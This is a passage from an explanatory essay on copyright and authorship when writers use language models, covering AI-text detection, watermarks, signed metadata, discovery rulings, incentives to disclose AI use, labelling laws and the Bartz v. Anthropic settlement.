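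Mixed texts were harder to classify. In a smaller sample of 860 documents, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly classified the prose of all the human-written texts and 96.5 per cent of the fully generated ones. It did so for 81 per cent of the texts in which a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written, rewritten or polished the prose.

Part of the difficulty is that test collections, detectors and copyright law treat edited text differently. The test collections count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and one of them includes versions in which the model changed a median of only 2 per cent of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on these documents. Under copyright law, if a model fixed the grammar in the handbook's 1,000 rephrased words, the person still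 owns nearly all of the wording, even if a detector correctly detects the model's involvement.

### Why a score does not settle authorship

A detector estimates whether the words came from a person or a model, but a court needs to know who made the creative choices. The answers are often the same, but not always. Someone who retypes a chapter generated by a model has made none of the creative choices in it. If they heavily rewrite a generated page instead, they own their changes, even if enough of the model's style remains for a detector to label the whole page as AI.

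If a detector finds that a person supplied a text's ideas, that person could have a strong copyright claim or none at all. Desai and colleagues count a text's claims, events and organisation as its ideas. Copyright never protects a claim about how to chase a late invoice, but it can protect a detailed sequence of scenes or an original arrangement of advice.

Some models can also name the human author of a text, but mainly when they have seen that person's other writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them. Claude Opus 5.5 could not name the writer of any of 91 stories by unfamiliar authors, so this kind of evidence would not help a first-time author.

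A model can also imitate a person's style. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a forum, and asked it to write two comments as that person. For 74 of the 166 accounts that the model was very familiar with and had identified from real comments, it later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real user. A chapter that sounds like its supposed author may therefore come from a model familiar with the author's work.

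### Finding the joins

Someone who wants to copy only the free parts of the handbook needs to know where they begin and end. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, adapted a statistical method for finding sudden changes in a series of measurements. Their program first gives each sentence a detector score, which tends to be higher for generated text. It then considers every place where the text could be split and calculates

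√(ab ÷ (a + b)) × the difference between the average scores on the two sides,

where a and b are the numbers of sentences on each side. Suppose five sentences score 1 and the next five score 3. Splitting the text after the fifth sentence gives √(25 ÷ 10) × 2, or about 3.2. Splitting it after the third gives only about 2.1, so the program chooses the fifth. Scores for short sentences are unreliable, so an improved version gives more weight to long ones.

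The researchers tested the method on 100 human-written documents from each of three collections. They had models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5, regenerate part of each document. In the main test, each document had one join between human and model text, at a random position. To measure the error, the researchers moved a window along the text and recorded how often the method found the wrong number of joins inside it, so a perfect score is zero.

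| Method | WikiQA | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted change-point method | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Judging each sentence separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Asking the model that rewrote the text | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The new method is clearly better than judging sentences one at a time, but it is still too imprecise for a publisher to use to decide which sentences are free to copy. In the stories, it found on average 2.6 joins too many. The last row may already be out of date, because Desai and colleagues found that newer models are much better at recognising generated text, although they tested whole documents and did not ask the models to find joins.

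The method also assumes that each stretch of text comes entirely from a person or entirely from a model. That suits the handbook's 4,000 typed words and 3,000 unchanged words, but in the other 3,000 a single sentence can contain words from both. Li and colleagues also tested the method on CoAuthor, a collection of real human–AI writing in which some sentences are labelled as collaborative. The method again located the joins more accurately than the alternatives, but a program trained on CoAuthor estimated their number better.

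### Watermarks in the choice of words

A provider can make its output easier to recognise by slightly biasing the choice of words. In a 2023 design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the program uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a bonus to the score of every green token before choosing the next token. The lists change at each step, so readers don't notice a pattern.

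In the earlier example, four candidate tokens had scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If the second and third are green and get a bonus of 2, their combined probability rises from 34 to 79 per cent. The first token is still possible but no longer the most likely.

Anyone with the key can recompute the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 green tokens is more than five standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million texts.

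Paraphrasing removes much of this evidence. A replacement word is as likely to be red as green, and changing one word also changes the lists for the next. Suppose a person rewrites the passage so that only 50 of the 200 tokens keep the original pattern. If 70 per cent of those 50 and half of the other 150 are green, the total falls to 110. An ordinary human text would reach that total about nine times in a hundred, so it is weak evidence. Amin and colleagues also cite theoretical work on the impossibility of strong watermarks, which an attacker could not remove without spoiling the text.

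A watermark is a pattern in the words, so it can help identify a model's text even when someone has retyped it word for word. But a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since the author may have used a model that doesn't add one. Even a model that does add one can't leave a clear pattern in instructions such as "Enter the date and the invoice number", which allow too little choice of wording. A watermark in the 1,000 rephrased words would show that a model had chosen the wording, but not how much of the person's draft had survived.

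### Signed metadata

Signed metadata records a file's history alongside its contents. The program that creates or edits the file writes a short statement, for example that an AI system generated it on a certain date. The program adds a hash of the contents and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the statement and whether the contents have changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes the main standard for this. Interest in such systems has grown partly because some laws require labels on generated material.

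Text often loses its signed statement because people rarely pass on the original file. When someone copies a paragraph into an email, the computer copies the characters and perhaps their formatting, but the signed statement stays in the old file. A program can instead hide the statement among the letters as invisible characters. These usually survive copying and pasting, but retyping the paragraph or filtering them out removes them.

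Even intact metadata proves only what the signing program could record. A word processor can certify that somebody typed 4,000 words over three weeks, but it can't detect whether that person was copying them from another screen.

### How the evidence reaches a court

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in 2025 for training on their films and characters and for generating copies of them. Midjourney asked for records of the studios' use of AI. *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios on 15 June 2026 to produce some of those records but rejected the broader requests.

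*Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) reports that Judge Richlin required the studios to produce documents showing when they approved generative AI for consumer-facing images or video of the characters in the lawsuit. The studios must also show whether they developed or trained such tools themselves. They need not hand over records about AI tools meant only for internal use.

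The studios had already agreed to disclose the prompts behind the Midjourney images in their complaint, along with the other images those prompts produced at the time. The judge let them withhold prompts they had tried but whose results they had not used. He treated these as work product, material that a party prepares for a lawsuit and can usually keep from its opponent. But Midjourney was still free to search its own servers for the same prompts.

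A court can learn only a limited amount from the prompts a party chooses to show. *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney's motion to compel discovery* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) notes that it is unclear how many attempts the studios needed to get the images in their complaint, and that a judge in a case against Anthropic had considered such statistics relevant. An author could similarly show the one detailed prompt that worked and leave out fifty vague ones.

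The order may still change. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that Midjourney asked for a review on 29 June. *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that District Judge Kronstadt questioned the limits at a hearing in August. No ruling on the review had appeared by early December.

The dispute concerns fair use, so the order does not decide what an author must disclose when authorship itself is contested. The argument for disclosure would be stronger then, because the prompts and drafts would help show whether the plaintiff owned the words. The work-product rule would not normally cover prompts someone typed to write a handbook, because that person was not preparing for a lawsuit. It might cover experiments the author's lawyer ran later, such as re-entering the old prompts to see which parts of the output stayed the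 same.

### The cost in privacy

A complete prompt log can show who wrote a chapter, but it can also expose private information. People paste clients' names, unpublished work and personal problems into the chatbot they write with, sometimes in the same conversation. In a lawsuit, the opponent's lawyers may read some of this material, although judges can restrict who sees it.

Providers' records can also end up in other people's lawsuits. Courts ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT logs to plaintiffs in copyright cases. OpenAI (2025) objected in December, but the magistrate judge refused to suspend the orders while a district judge considered the objection. Removing users' names from logs only partly protects them, because a model may recognise a well-known writer's style. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, correct identifications of who wrote private peer reviews fell from about 41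 to 15 per cent when another model disguised the style.

An author who uses a separate account or project for each book can hand over the record of one book without exposing years of unrelated conversations. Routinely deleting old chats is also reasonable, but deleting relevant ones after a dispute has begun can lead to penalties and make the author look dishonest.

### A minimal record for the handbook

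The handbook's author doesn't need to film every writing session. A folder with six items would cover most disputes.

| What to keep | What it would help prove |
|---|---|
| Dated drafts of the 4,000 typed words, with their version history | That the text grew gradually in the person's account, which supports the claim that they wrote it |
| The full conversation behind the 3,000 unchanged words, including failed attempts | Which words the model generated, and how detailed the person's directions were |
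| The model's first version of the 2,000 rewritten words | Which changes the person made and can claim |
| The person's draft of the 1,000 rephrased words, saved before the model saw it | How much of the person's expression survived |
| A short list, made during the writing, of how each passage came about | What belongs in a registration disclaimer or a contract |
| A copy of the folder, or its hash, with an editor or lawyer | That the records existed by that date |

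The conversation matters most if the author wants to claim the 3,000 unchanged words in a country such as China, where detailed directions might be enough for copyright. In the United States, the same conversation would probably help a rival by showing that the model composed the sentences. The two earlier versions in the third and fourth rows are useful in both countries but are the easiest to lose, because most people save over a draft once they have a better one.

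## Whether writers gain by disclosing their use of a model

The handbook's author can keep perfect records of the writing and still tell nobody that a model generated part of it. Whether the author loses anything by disclosing this depends on what the generated words are worth, how likely somebody is to find out anyway, and how readers react.

### When concealment pays

Suppose the author would earn W by claiming the whole handbook as their own writing and D by honestly claiming only the human parts. If they conceal the model's share and somebody exposes them, they lose W and pay a penalty P, such as legal costs or a refund to a publisher. If q is the chance of exposure, concealment brings in on average

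(1 − q) × W − q × P.

This is more than D whenever q is below

(W − D) ÷ (W + P).

If, for illustration, W is $10,000, D is $6,000 and P is $2,000, the limit is 4,000 ÷ 12,000, or one third. An author who cares only about money would then conceal the model's use if they put the chance of exposure below one third. If disclosure also cost $1,000 in sales, D would fall to $5,000 and the limit would rise to about 42 per cent.

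The formula assumes that an author who is exposed loses everything, which may be too harsh. Kris Kashtanova kept a registration for the human parts of *Zarya of the Dawn* after the Copyright Office learned about the pictures. If the handbook's author could likewise fall back on the $6,000 claim and pay only the penalty, they would gain on average by concealing whenever the chance of exposure was below two thirds. Leniency towards honest mistakes therefore also helps people who can pass off concealment as a mistake.

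But the gap between W and D may be small. The extra $4,000 is what the author gains by keeping other people from copying the generated words. If nobody would have copied them, W and D are equal and copyright gives the author no reason to hide the use of a model. The only remaining reason is the $1,000 in lost sales, and the limit falls to about 8 per cent. TechnoLlama suggested in February 2025 that the heaviest users of generative tools have little interest in claiming copyright, while commercial users either avoid the tools or use them without saying so. That was one observer's impression, but it fits the calculation, since a business usually has more to lose from copying and from a bad reaction to disclosure.

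The lost sales also depend on whom the author tells. A disclaimer in a copyright registration is on the public record, but a reader would have to look it up. An author can therefore tell the Copyright Office and a publisher about the model without mentioning it on the cover.

### How the authorship rule changes the sums

The table applies the same illustrative figures to three kinds of law. D is $10,000 for an author whose honest claim covers the whole text.

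| Rule | Example | Value of an honest claim | Concealment pays below | With $1,000 in lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim excludes machine text | United States | $6,000 | 33% | 42% |
| The claimant must prove a creative process | China, after detailed, recorded directions | $10,000 | Never | 8% |
| The same rule | China, after a few general requests | $6,000 | 33% | 42% |
| Output has an owner whoever composed it | United Kingdom, if section 9(3) applies | $10,000 | Never | 8% |

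The American rule gives writers a reason to hide their use of a model, because any generated sentence they disclose is excluded from their copyright claim. Writers who hide it risk losing their registration, but only if somebody finds out.

In China, where authors need proof of process, an author who gave the model detailed directions has good reason to disclose the conversation, because it is the best evidence for the author's claim, as the pendant case showed. But an author who made only a few general requests has as much reason to hide the conversation as an American does, because it wouldn't show a real contribution.

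Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives British authors little reason to hide their use of a model. An author who admits that a model wrote a chapter may still own it. There is still a small incentive to conceal the model's role, because ordinary copyright lasts longer and includes the right to be named. If Parliament repeals the section, British authors will face much the same choice as Americans.

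### What the registration figures can and cannot prove

Perlmutter testified in May 2026 that the Copyright Office had registered more than 7,000 claims with disclaimers of AI-generated material, although one would expect few applicants to include them if American law rewards silence. Three weeks earlier, Schliep (2026) had reported more than 6,000 in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*, but both figures are rounded, so the difference is a poor measure of growth.

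The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report 2025* records 415,780 registrations in fiscal 2025. The 7,000 disclaimed claims equal 1.7 per cent of that number, but this share is too high because the claims built up over more than three years. A fairer estimate would count registrations from 16 March 2023, when the Office published its guidance.

| Period | Registrations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March to 30 September 2023 | About 239,000 | 6.5 months' share of that fiscal year's 441,526 |
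| Fiscal 2024 | 424,155 | Official total |
| Fiscal 2025 | 415,780 | Official total |
| 1 October 2025 to 12 May 2026 | About 208,000 | Six months at the 2025 rate, because a government shutdown stopped processing until 12 November |
| Total | About 1.29 million | |

On this estimate, about 0.5 per cent of registrations, or one in 180, disclaimed AI material. The share for text is unknown, because Perlmutter did not divide the 7,000 by type of work. Literary works, which include computer programs, made up 41 per cent of registrations in fiscal 2025. Even if every disclaimer were for a literary work, the share of literary registrations with one would be about 1.3 per cent.

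These figures look tiny compared with the number of writers who use AI. The book-marketing company BookBub surveyed 1,229 authors, most of them self-published, and 45 per cent said they were using generative AI for their work. There are several innocent explanations for the gap, so it doesn't prove that nearly all writers who use AI hide it from the Copyright Office.

Many writers who use AI have nothing to disclaim, because the most common uses don't put generated sentences into the book. Of the surveyed authors who used AI, 81 per cent used it for research, and the next most common uses were marketing material and outlining.

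Many copyright registrations come from urban areas where people are older, more educated and better paid, according to a study by the Copyright Office's economists summarised in the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026).

Most importantly, many books with generated text are probably never registered with the Copyright Office, so their authors never have to decide whether to disclaim that text. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that the number of new titles appearing on Amazon each month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. They ran a detector on more than 50,000 randomly chosen ebooks and found AI text in 30 per cent of those released in 2023, 45 per cent in 2024 and over 60 per cent during 2025. Yet annual registrations of non-dramatic literary works were 152,000 in 2020 and 156,000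 in 2024.

The low share is therefore consistent with widespread concealment but does not prove it. A better test would be to run a detector on a random sample of books registered since March 2023 without a disclaimer. The detector would also flag some books in which a model had only polished an author's own prose, so the researchers would still have to ask those authors for their drafts.

In BookBub's survey, 74 per cent of the authors who used AI did not disclose it to readers. Some explained that they did not use it for the writing itself, and another answered, "Honestly it's no one's business if I use AI."

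*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) notes that researchers seem more willing to disclose harmless uses, such as copyediting, than to admit that a model generated text. It also cites signs that people remove words widely known as signs of AI writing, such as "delve", but leave subtler ones. They may just dislike the word, but some may be trying to hide that they used a model.

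### How readers judge text they believe a model wrote

The $1,000 loss in the calculation assumes that readers think less of a text once they know the writer used a model. The largest test of this is *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, in which Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. They showed people the same creative writing but told some that a person had written it and others that an AI model had. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

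One of these experiments is especially relevant to mixed texts. The researchers gave each of 1,572 people one of five prize-winning short stories from 2018 to 2022, with one of three labels. Stories credited to an AI model scored 0.393 points lower for appeal than stories credited to a person. The study's *Online Appendix* reports that stories credited to a person using an AI model scored 0.390 points lower than those credited to a person alone. Readers therefore penalised using a model about as much as full automation, at least when the label did not say how much the person had done. The handbook's author might face the full penalty for disclosing a model that generated less than half the words.

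A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude generate two stories of about 200 words and gave 254 people one story each. They credited the story to "J. Taylor", credited it to Claude, or showed it without an author.

| Label | Average rating out of 7 | Estimated writing time |
|---|---|---|
| J. Taylor, a human writer | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
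| No author named | 4.37 | 75 minutes |
| Claude | 4.52 | 6 minutes |

The differences in ratings were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to detect a modest effect. Texts with the Claude label scored about 4 per cent below those with the human label, close to the 6.2 per cent gap in the larger project. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the smaller one is only weak evidence that the penalty has disappeared.

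The unlabelled story scored lowest of all, which raises a different doubt about whether authors lose anything by naming the model instead of saying nothing. But most books carry a person's name on the cover, which works more like the J. Taylor label than like no label, so for books the right comparison is probably between a human author and an AI one.

How much work readers think went into a story may explain part of the penalty. Among readers who saw the Claude label, those who thought the story had taken longer to write tended to enjoy it more, with a correlation of 0.37. This suggests that an author might do better with a specific note, such as "I rewrote every generated chapter over six weeks", than with just "written with AI". But the causation could run the other way, since people who enjoy a story may assume that somebody worked hard on it. Testing this would require an experiment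 that varies the stated effort.

The effect of disclosure also depends on the audience. Todasco and Cesare found that people with a more positive view of AI were much more willing to recommend the story credited to Claude, while their view of AI made less difference to whether they recommended the one credited to a person. A handbook for owners of software businesses may therefore lose fewer readers through disclosure than a poetry collection would.

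These results do not translate directly into lost sales. In one experiment by Raj and colleagues, 864 people could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample, and the AI label had no significant effect on how many did. This is only slightly reassuring, because ten cents is a small stake and the label had no significant overall effect on appeal in that experiment either. The $1,000 loss is therefore a guess, and the evidence supports a loss more strongly than it supports that amount.

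### How writers judge their own part

*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), a study of 727 people, found that readers were more likely than writers to consider disclosure necessary. The gap widened when the writer had used AI without much deliberate intention, because readers then saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. A writer who absent-mindedly accepts a suggested paragraph may not think of that as using AI, while a reader may see the paragraph as something nobody thought about.

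According to research reviewed in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025), writers' decisions to disclose also depend on the type of task, fear of readers' judgment, and whether the writer or the program started the exchange. These factors don't determine who owns the text.

A writer's sense of authorship can also change during a single session. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in half an hour, with GPT-4.1 available in a chat window. After each exchange, participants rated on a seven-point scale how confident they were of finishing the task alone and how much they trusted the model. Confidence fell by an average of 0.115 points per exchange and trust rose by 0.111. The average participant had fewer than five exchanges, so the typical loss of confidence was about half a point.

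Participants varied widely around these averages. Confidence stayed stable for 171 participants, fell by at least two points for 83, and fell but recovered for 33. Those whose confidence fell asked the model for more direct edits than the stable group, and their final essays shared more wording with its replies. They also felt less like the authors of their essays. Participants whose confidence recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose confidence kept falling.

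For copyright, asking a model for feedback is safer than asking it for edits, because the writer then makes the changes. The study cannot establish whether people asked for edits because they had lost confidence or lost confidence because they saw polished edits.

The results suggest that writers should not rely only on their sense of authorship when filling in a disclaimer. Based on effect sizes calculated from the published test statistics, differences between the three confidence groups account for about 21 per cent of the variation in how strongly people felt like the author, but only about 4 per cent of the variation in how much wording they shared with the model. The groups therefore differed much more in how they felt than in how much they had copied. An author may sincerely feel that the whole handbook is theirs and still need to disclaim 3,000 words of it.

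### Laws that require a label

Some laws require disclosure whether or not the writer gains by it. The transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, apply from 2 August 2026. Under Article 50, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

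This exception covers most books and newspapers that have an editor. It differs sharply from the European test for copyright. An editor who reads the 3,000 unchanged words carefully, approves them and takes responsibility for them may not need to label them, but has made no creative choices in their wording. The handbook can therefore be sold in Munich without a label, even though those words have no copyright. Much of it would probably not need a label anyway, because advice on filing receipts is hardly a matter of public interest, although a chapter on a new tax law might be.

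Article 50 also requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. These marks may affect a writer more than the disclosure duty does, because they raise the chance of exposure in the calculation above. But careful rewriting or retyping can remove many of them.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to add visible labels to generated text in many situations and to put hidden ones in the file's metadata. A person who posts generated material online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and can mark a post as suspected AI material even if the user declared nothing. A provider may supply text without a visible label if the user asks, but must make the user responsible for labelling and keep a record for at least six months.

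In China, an author who gave a model detailed directions can label a chapter as written with the model and still claim copyright in it. In the United States, a rival can use the same label to identify text to copy.

### Rules of booksellers, journals and certificates

Private rules affect more writers than these laws do. Reimers and Waldfogel explain that Amazon requires authors who publish through its Kindle service to tell it about AI-generated text, but not about AI assistance, and that it does not pass the information on to buyers. An honest answer therefore does not deter buyers. The Authors Guild wants publishers and platforms to label works in which AI generated a significant portion.

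*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a platform whose viewers value content less when it is labelled as AI-generated, and less still if the platform catches a creator hiding the use of AI. In this model, requiring disclosure is best for the platform only when AI content is moderately valuable and saves a moderate amount of money. As AI improves, the platform's best policy moves from strict enforcement to partial screening and finally to none. Creators as a group earn less under mandatory disclosure, even where the platform earns more. The model covers advertising revenue but not copyright, which in the United States would give creators another reason not to disclose.

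Scholarly journals usually require authors to disclose that they used a model. Some require disclosure of any use, but an exception for copyediting is becoming standard, according to *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*. The exception spares authors from reporting minor corrections, but it also gives them a reason to describe heavier rewriting as copyediting. An association of academic publishers has proposed nine categories of use to make journals' disclosure rules more consistent.

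Certificates instead let writers advertise that they did not use generated text. The Authors Guild launched its "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. It allows only minor uses, such as spelling and grammar checks, so the handbook would not qualify. If many human writers adopted such marks, readers might begin to suspect books without one, and staying silent would become less profitable. However, the mark depends largely on the author's word, so a dishonest writer can claim it too, at the risk of a larger penalty if somebody exposes the lie.

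The handbook's author could owe different answers about the same words.

| Who is asking | 3,000 words kept unchanged | 2,000 words heavily rewritten | 1,000 words rephrased by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Copyright Office | Exclude them | Claim the changes | Claim what survives of the draft |
| Amazon | Disclose | Disclose | Probably nothing to disclose |
| A journal that exempts copyediting | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose, unless the model only corrected the language |
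| Readers in the EU | A label only for public-interest text that nobody took editorial responsibility for | The same | The same |
| Readers on a Chinese platform | Label | Probably label | Probably label |

Text that a model wrote and an author then rewrote is the easiest to disclose incorrectly. Amazon counts text as AI-generated if a tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", while the Copyright Office accepts a claim to those edits. An author who registers the edits must still tell Amazon that a tool created the original text, and doing so does not give up the copyright in the edits.

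## How authorship rules affect the market for training data

Developers of language models need enormous amounts of text and have begun to pay for some of it. In the United States, a writer's chance of sharing in that money depends on owning a copyright and often on registering it in time. The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action.

### Which books qualified

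The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The following year Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites, as ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) recounts. The two sides then settled, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets four conditions for a book:

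- Anthropic downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries, and it is on an agreed list of works.
- It has an ISBN, the standard book number, or Amazon's equivalent.
- The owner registered it with the Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The owner also registered it before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of publication.

Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files, but only 482,460 works were on the settlement's list. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, many of the files were duplicates or foreign editions, and many other books were excluded because nobody had registered their copyrights in time.

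The registration conditions made it possible to sue on behalf of so many owners at once. Because of the presumption of validity, the court did not have to examine each book's authorship, and statutory damages meant nobody had to prove each owner's losses. The judge refused a request from several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, to widen the class. Owners of unlisted books keep their claims but must pursue them separately. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025) explains that these owners can't join the class by registering their books now.

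The $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement pays about $3,000 per work, four times the usual $750 minimum for statutory damages. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the listed works. The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they requested to about $101.56 million, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). That leaves roughly $195 more for each claimed work.

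The settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected date for the first payments. The Authors Guild put this instalment at $2,203.56 per work, or about 70 per cent of the full payment, which implies a total of about $3,150. The rest will follow after Anthropic's final deposit, which is due within 30 days of its stock market listing in November. Law360 reported in *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* that two law firms are appealing their exclusion from the fee award.

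The $3,150 is the price of settling a piracy claim, so it is a poor guide to what a developer would pay for permission to train on a book it had bought. Alsup had already ruled that training itself was lawful, and Anthropic told the court that it had not used any part of the two pirate collections to train a commercially released model. News reports still often describe the money as compensation for training Claude on pirated books.

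### What the handbook's author could claim

Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, so a handbook written with a current model could not be among them. Suppose another developer downloads the handbook from a pirate website and later settles on the same terms.

| What the author registered in time | Share of the settlement | Position in a separate lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole book, with the generated words disclaimed | One full payment, about $3,150 | Statutory damages for the book, but no claim to the generated words |
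| The whole book, without mentioning the model | Probably the same payment, unless somebody challenges the registration | The same claim, with a registration open to attack |
| Only the 5,000 words the person typed, as an unpublished draft | Doubtful, because the class matches registrations to published books | Statutory damages if the developer copied enough of the draft |
| Nothing | Nothing | Only provable losses or the developer's profits, after registering late |

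The payment is the same in the first two rows because the settlement pays per work, however many words the author's claim covers. An author who disclaims 3,000 words receives as much as one who wrote all 10,000. Authors therefore gain nothing here by concealing the model's share, and they risk losing the registration if they do. This makes the settlement an exception to the American incentive to hide generated text.

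A future defendant could argue that it should pay less for a book with little human writing. The court had no reason to consider this in the *Bartz* settlement, since few if any of the listed books would have contained much generated text.

The treatment of anthologies suggests that the per-work rule might pay for a book registered only for its arrangement. A publisher's registration of an anthology usually covers only the selection and arrangement of the stories. The Authors Guild advises that the writer of a story in a listed anthology probably gets nothing, because the story needed its own registration and book number. By the same logic, a book like Elisa Shupe's novel, registered only for its arrangement of generated passages, might earn a full payment although nobody owns its sentences. Downloading the complete file copies the arrangement too, even if the developer wanted only the sentences.

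Who receives the $3,150 depends on the publishing contract. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* notes that a self-published author keeps all of it. For most other books the default is an equal split with the publisher, which would leave the author about $1,575. Educational works have no default split, so the handbook's author might have to rely on the contract.

If a similar settlement paid $3,150 per title, paying the $65 registration fee would be worthwhile for an author who thought the chance of receiving that payment was above about one in fifty. Paying the same sum for every title favours an author who registers ten short books over one who registers a single long book.

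### What permission to train is worth

A developer that has obtained a book lawfully needs permission to train on it only if the training would otherwise infringe copyright. American judges disagree about when it would. Alsup accepted training as fair use and also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not proved harm to the market for their books. But he thought that better evidence of many competing machine-written books could often defeat a fair use defence. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Stephanos Bibas had already rejected fair use for a company that used legal summaries to build a rival research tool, and an appeals court agreed in 2025 to hear Ross's appeal. Perlmutter told the Senate that training will sometimes be fair use and sometimes not, depending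 partly on where the works came from and what safeguards the developer uses.

This uncertainty makes permission worth paying for. Suppose a developer sees a 20 per cent chance of losing a case over a registered book and expects to pay $3,150 if it loses. Avoiding that risk is worth up to $630. If the author never registered the book and could prove only $50 in losses, avoiding the risk is worth $10. Permission to use a text with no copyright is worth nothing, although the developer may still pay for a clean file or for access to unpublished text.

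The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access copy texts for data mining, including commercially, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Owners don't have to register a work to do this. A publisher can therefore charge for permission if it has posted a machine-readable reservation, but otherwise developers may be able to use the text for free. The AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations. The handbook's author could reserve rights in the human-written parts, but has no copyright in the 3,000 unchanged words.

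Judges have to decide how far this exception reaches. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that the exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot had reproduced too much of a news article. The Hungarian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether training a model involves copying protected text, whether the exception covers it and whether Google is responsible for what its chatbot returns. If the exception doesn't cover training, developers would have to license even texts whose owners have not reserved their rights.

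Some developers already buy licences. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors a three-year licence for selected older non-fiction books, worth $5,000 per title, with half going to the author. That $2,500 was more than half of what a *Bartz* payment would be, and it didn't require a lawsuit. Large archives sell for more. For example, News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

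These prices may also cover current news, well-organised files, the right to display extracts and protection against a lawsuit, so they can't be used to measure the value of human authorship alone. Perlmutter reported that licensing markets were emerging in several sectors, and her office recommended giving them time before the government intervenes.

### Model output as raw material

US copyright law lets anyone train a model on the handbook's 3,000 unchanged words without needing a fair use defence. The company whose model wrote them has more to lose from this than the handbook's author does, because a rival can use the model's output to help build a competing product.

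Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. A developer sends a strong model thousands of prompts, saves the replies, and adjusts a weaker model until it gives a high probability to the same words in the same situations. Distillation can be cheap. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had one of OpenAI's models generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500, about a cent each, and used them to train a smaller model that Meta had released.

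OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. The Alpaca team gave OpenAI's terms as one reason for prohibiting commercial use of its model. But like the licence in *ProCD*, such terms bind only people who agreed to them.

Developers can easily obtain published output without agreeing to any terms. Many users posted their ChatGPT conversations on the website ShareGPT, and in 2023 researchers used about 70,000 of them to train a model, Vicuna. A developer who collects such conversations, or buys the handbook and trains on it, without ever accepting OpenAI's terms has promised OpenAI nothing. OpenAI would have a better case against a developer who knowingly paid customers to extract answers, since many American states let a company sue an outsider for inducing a breach of contract.

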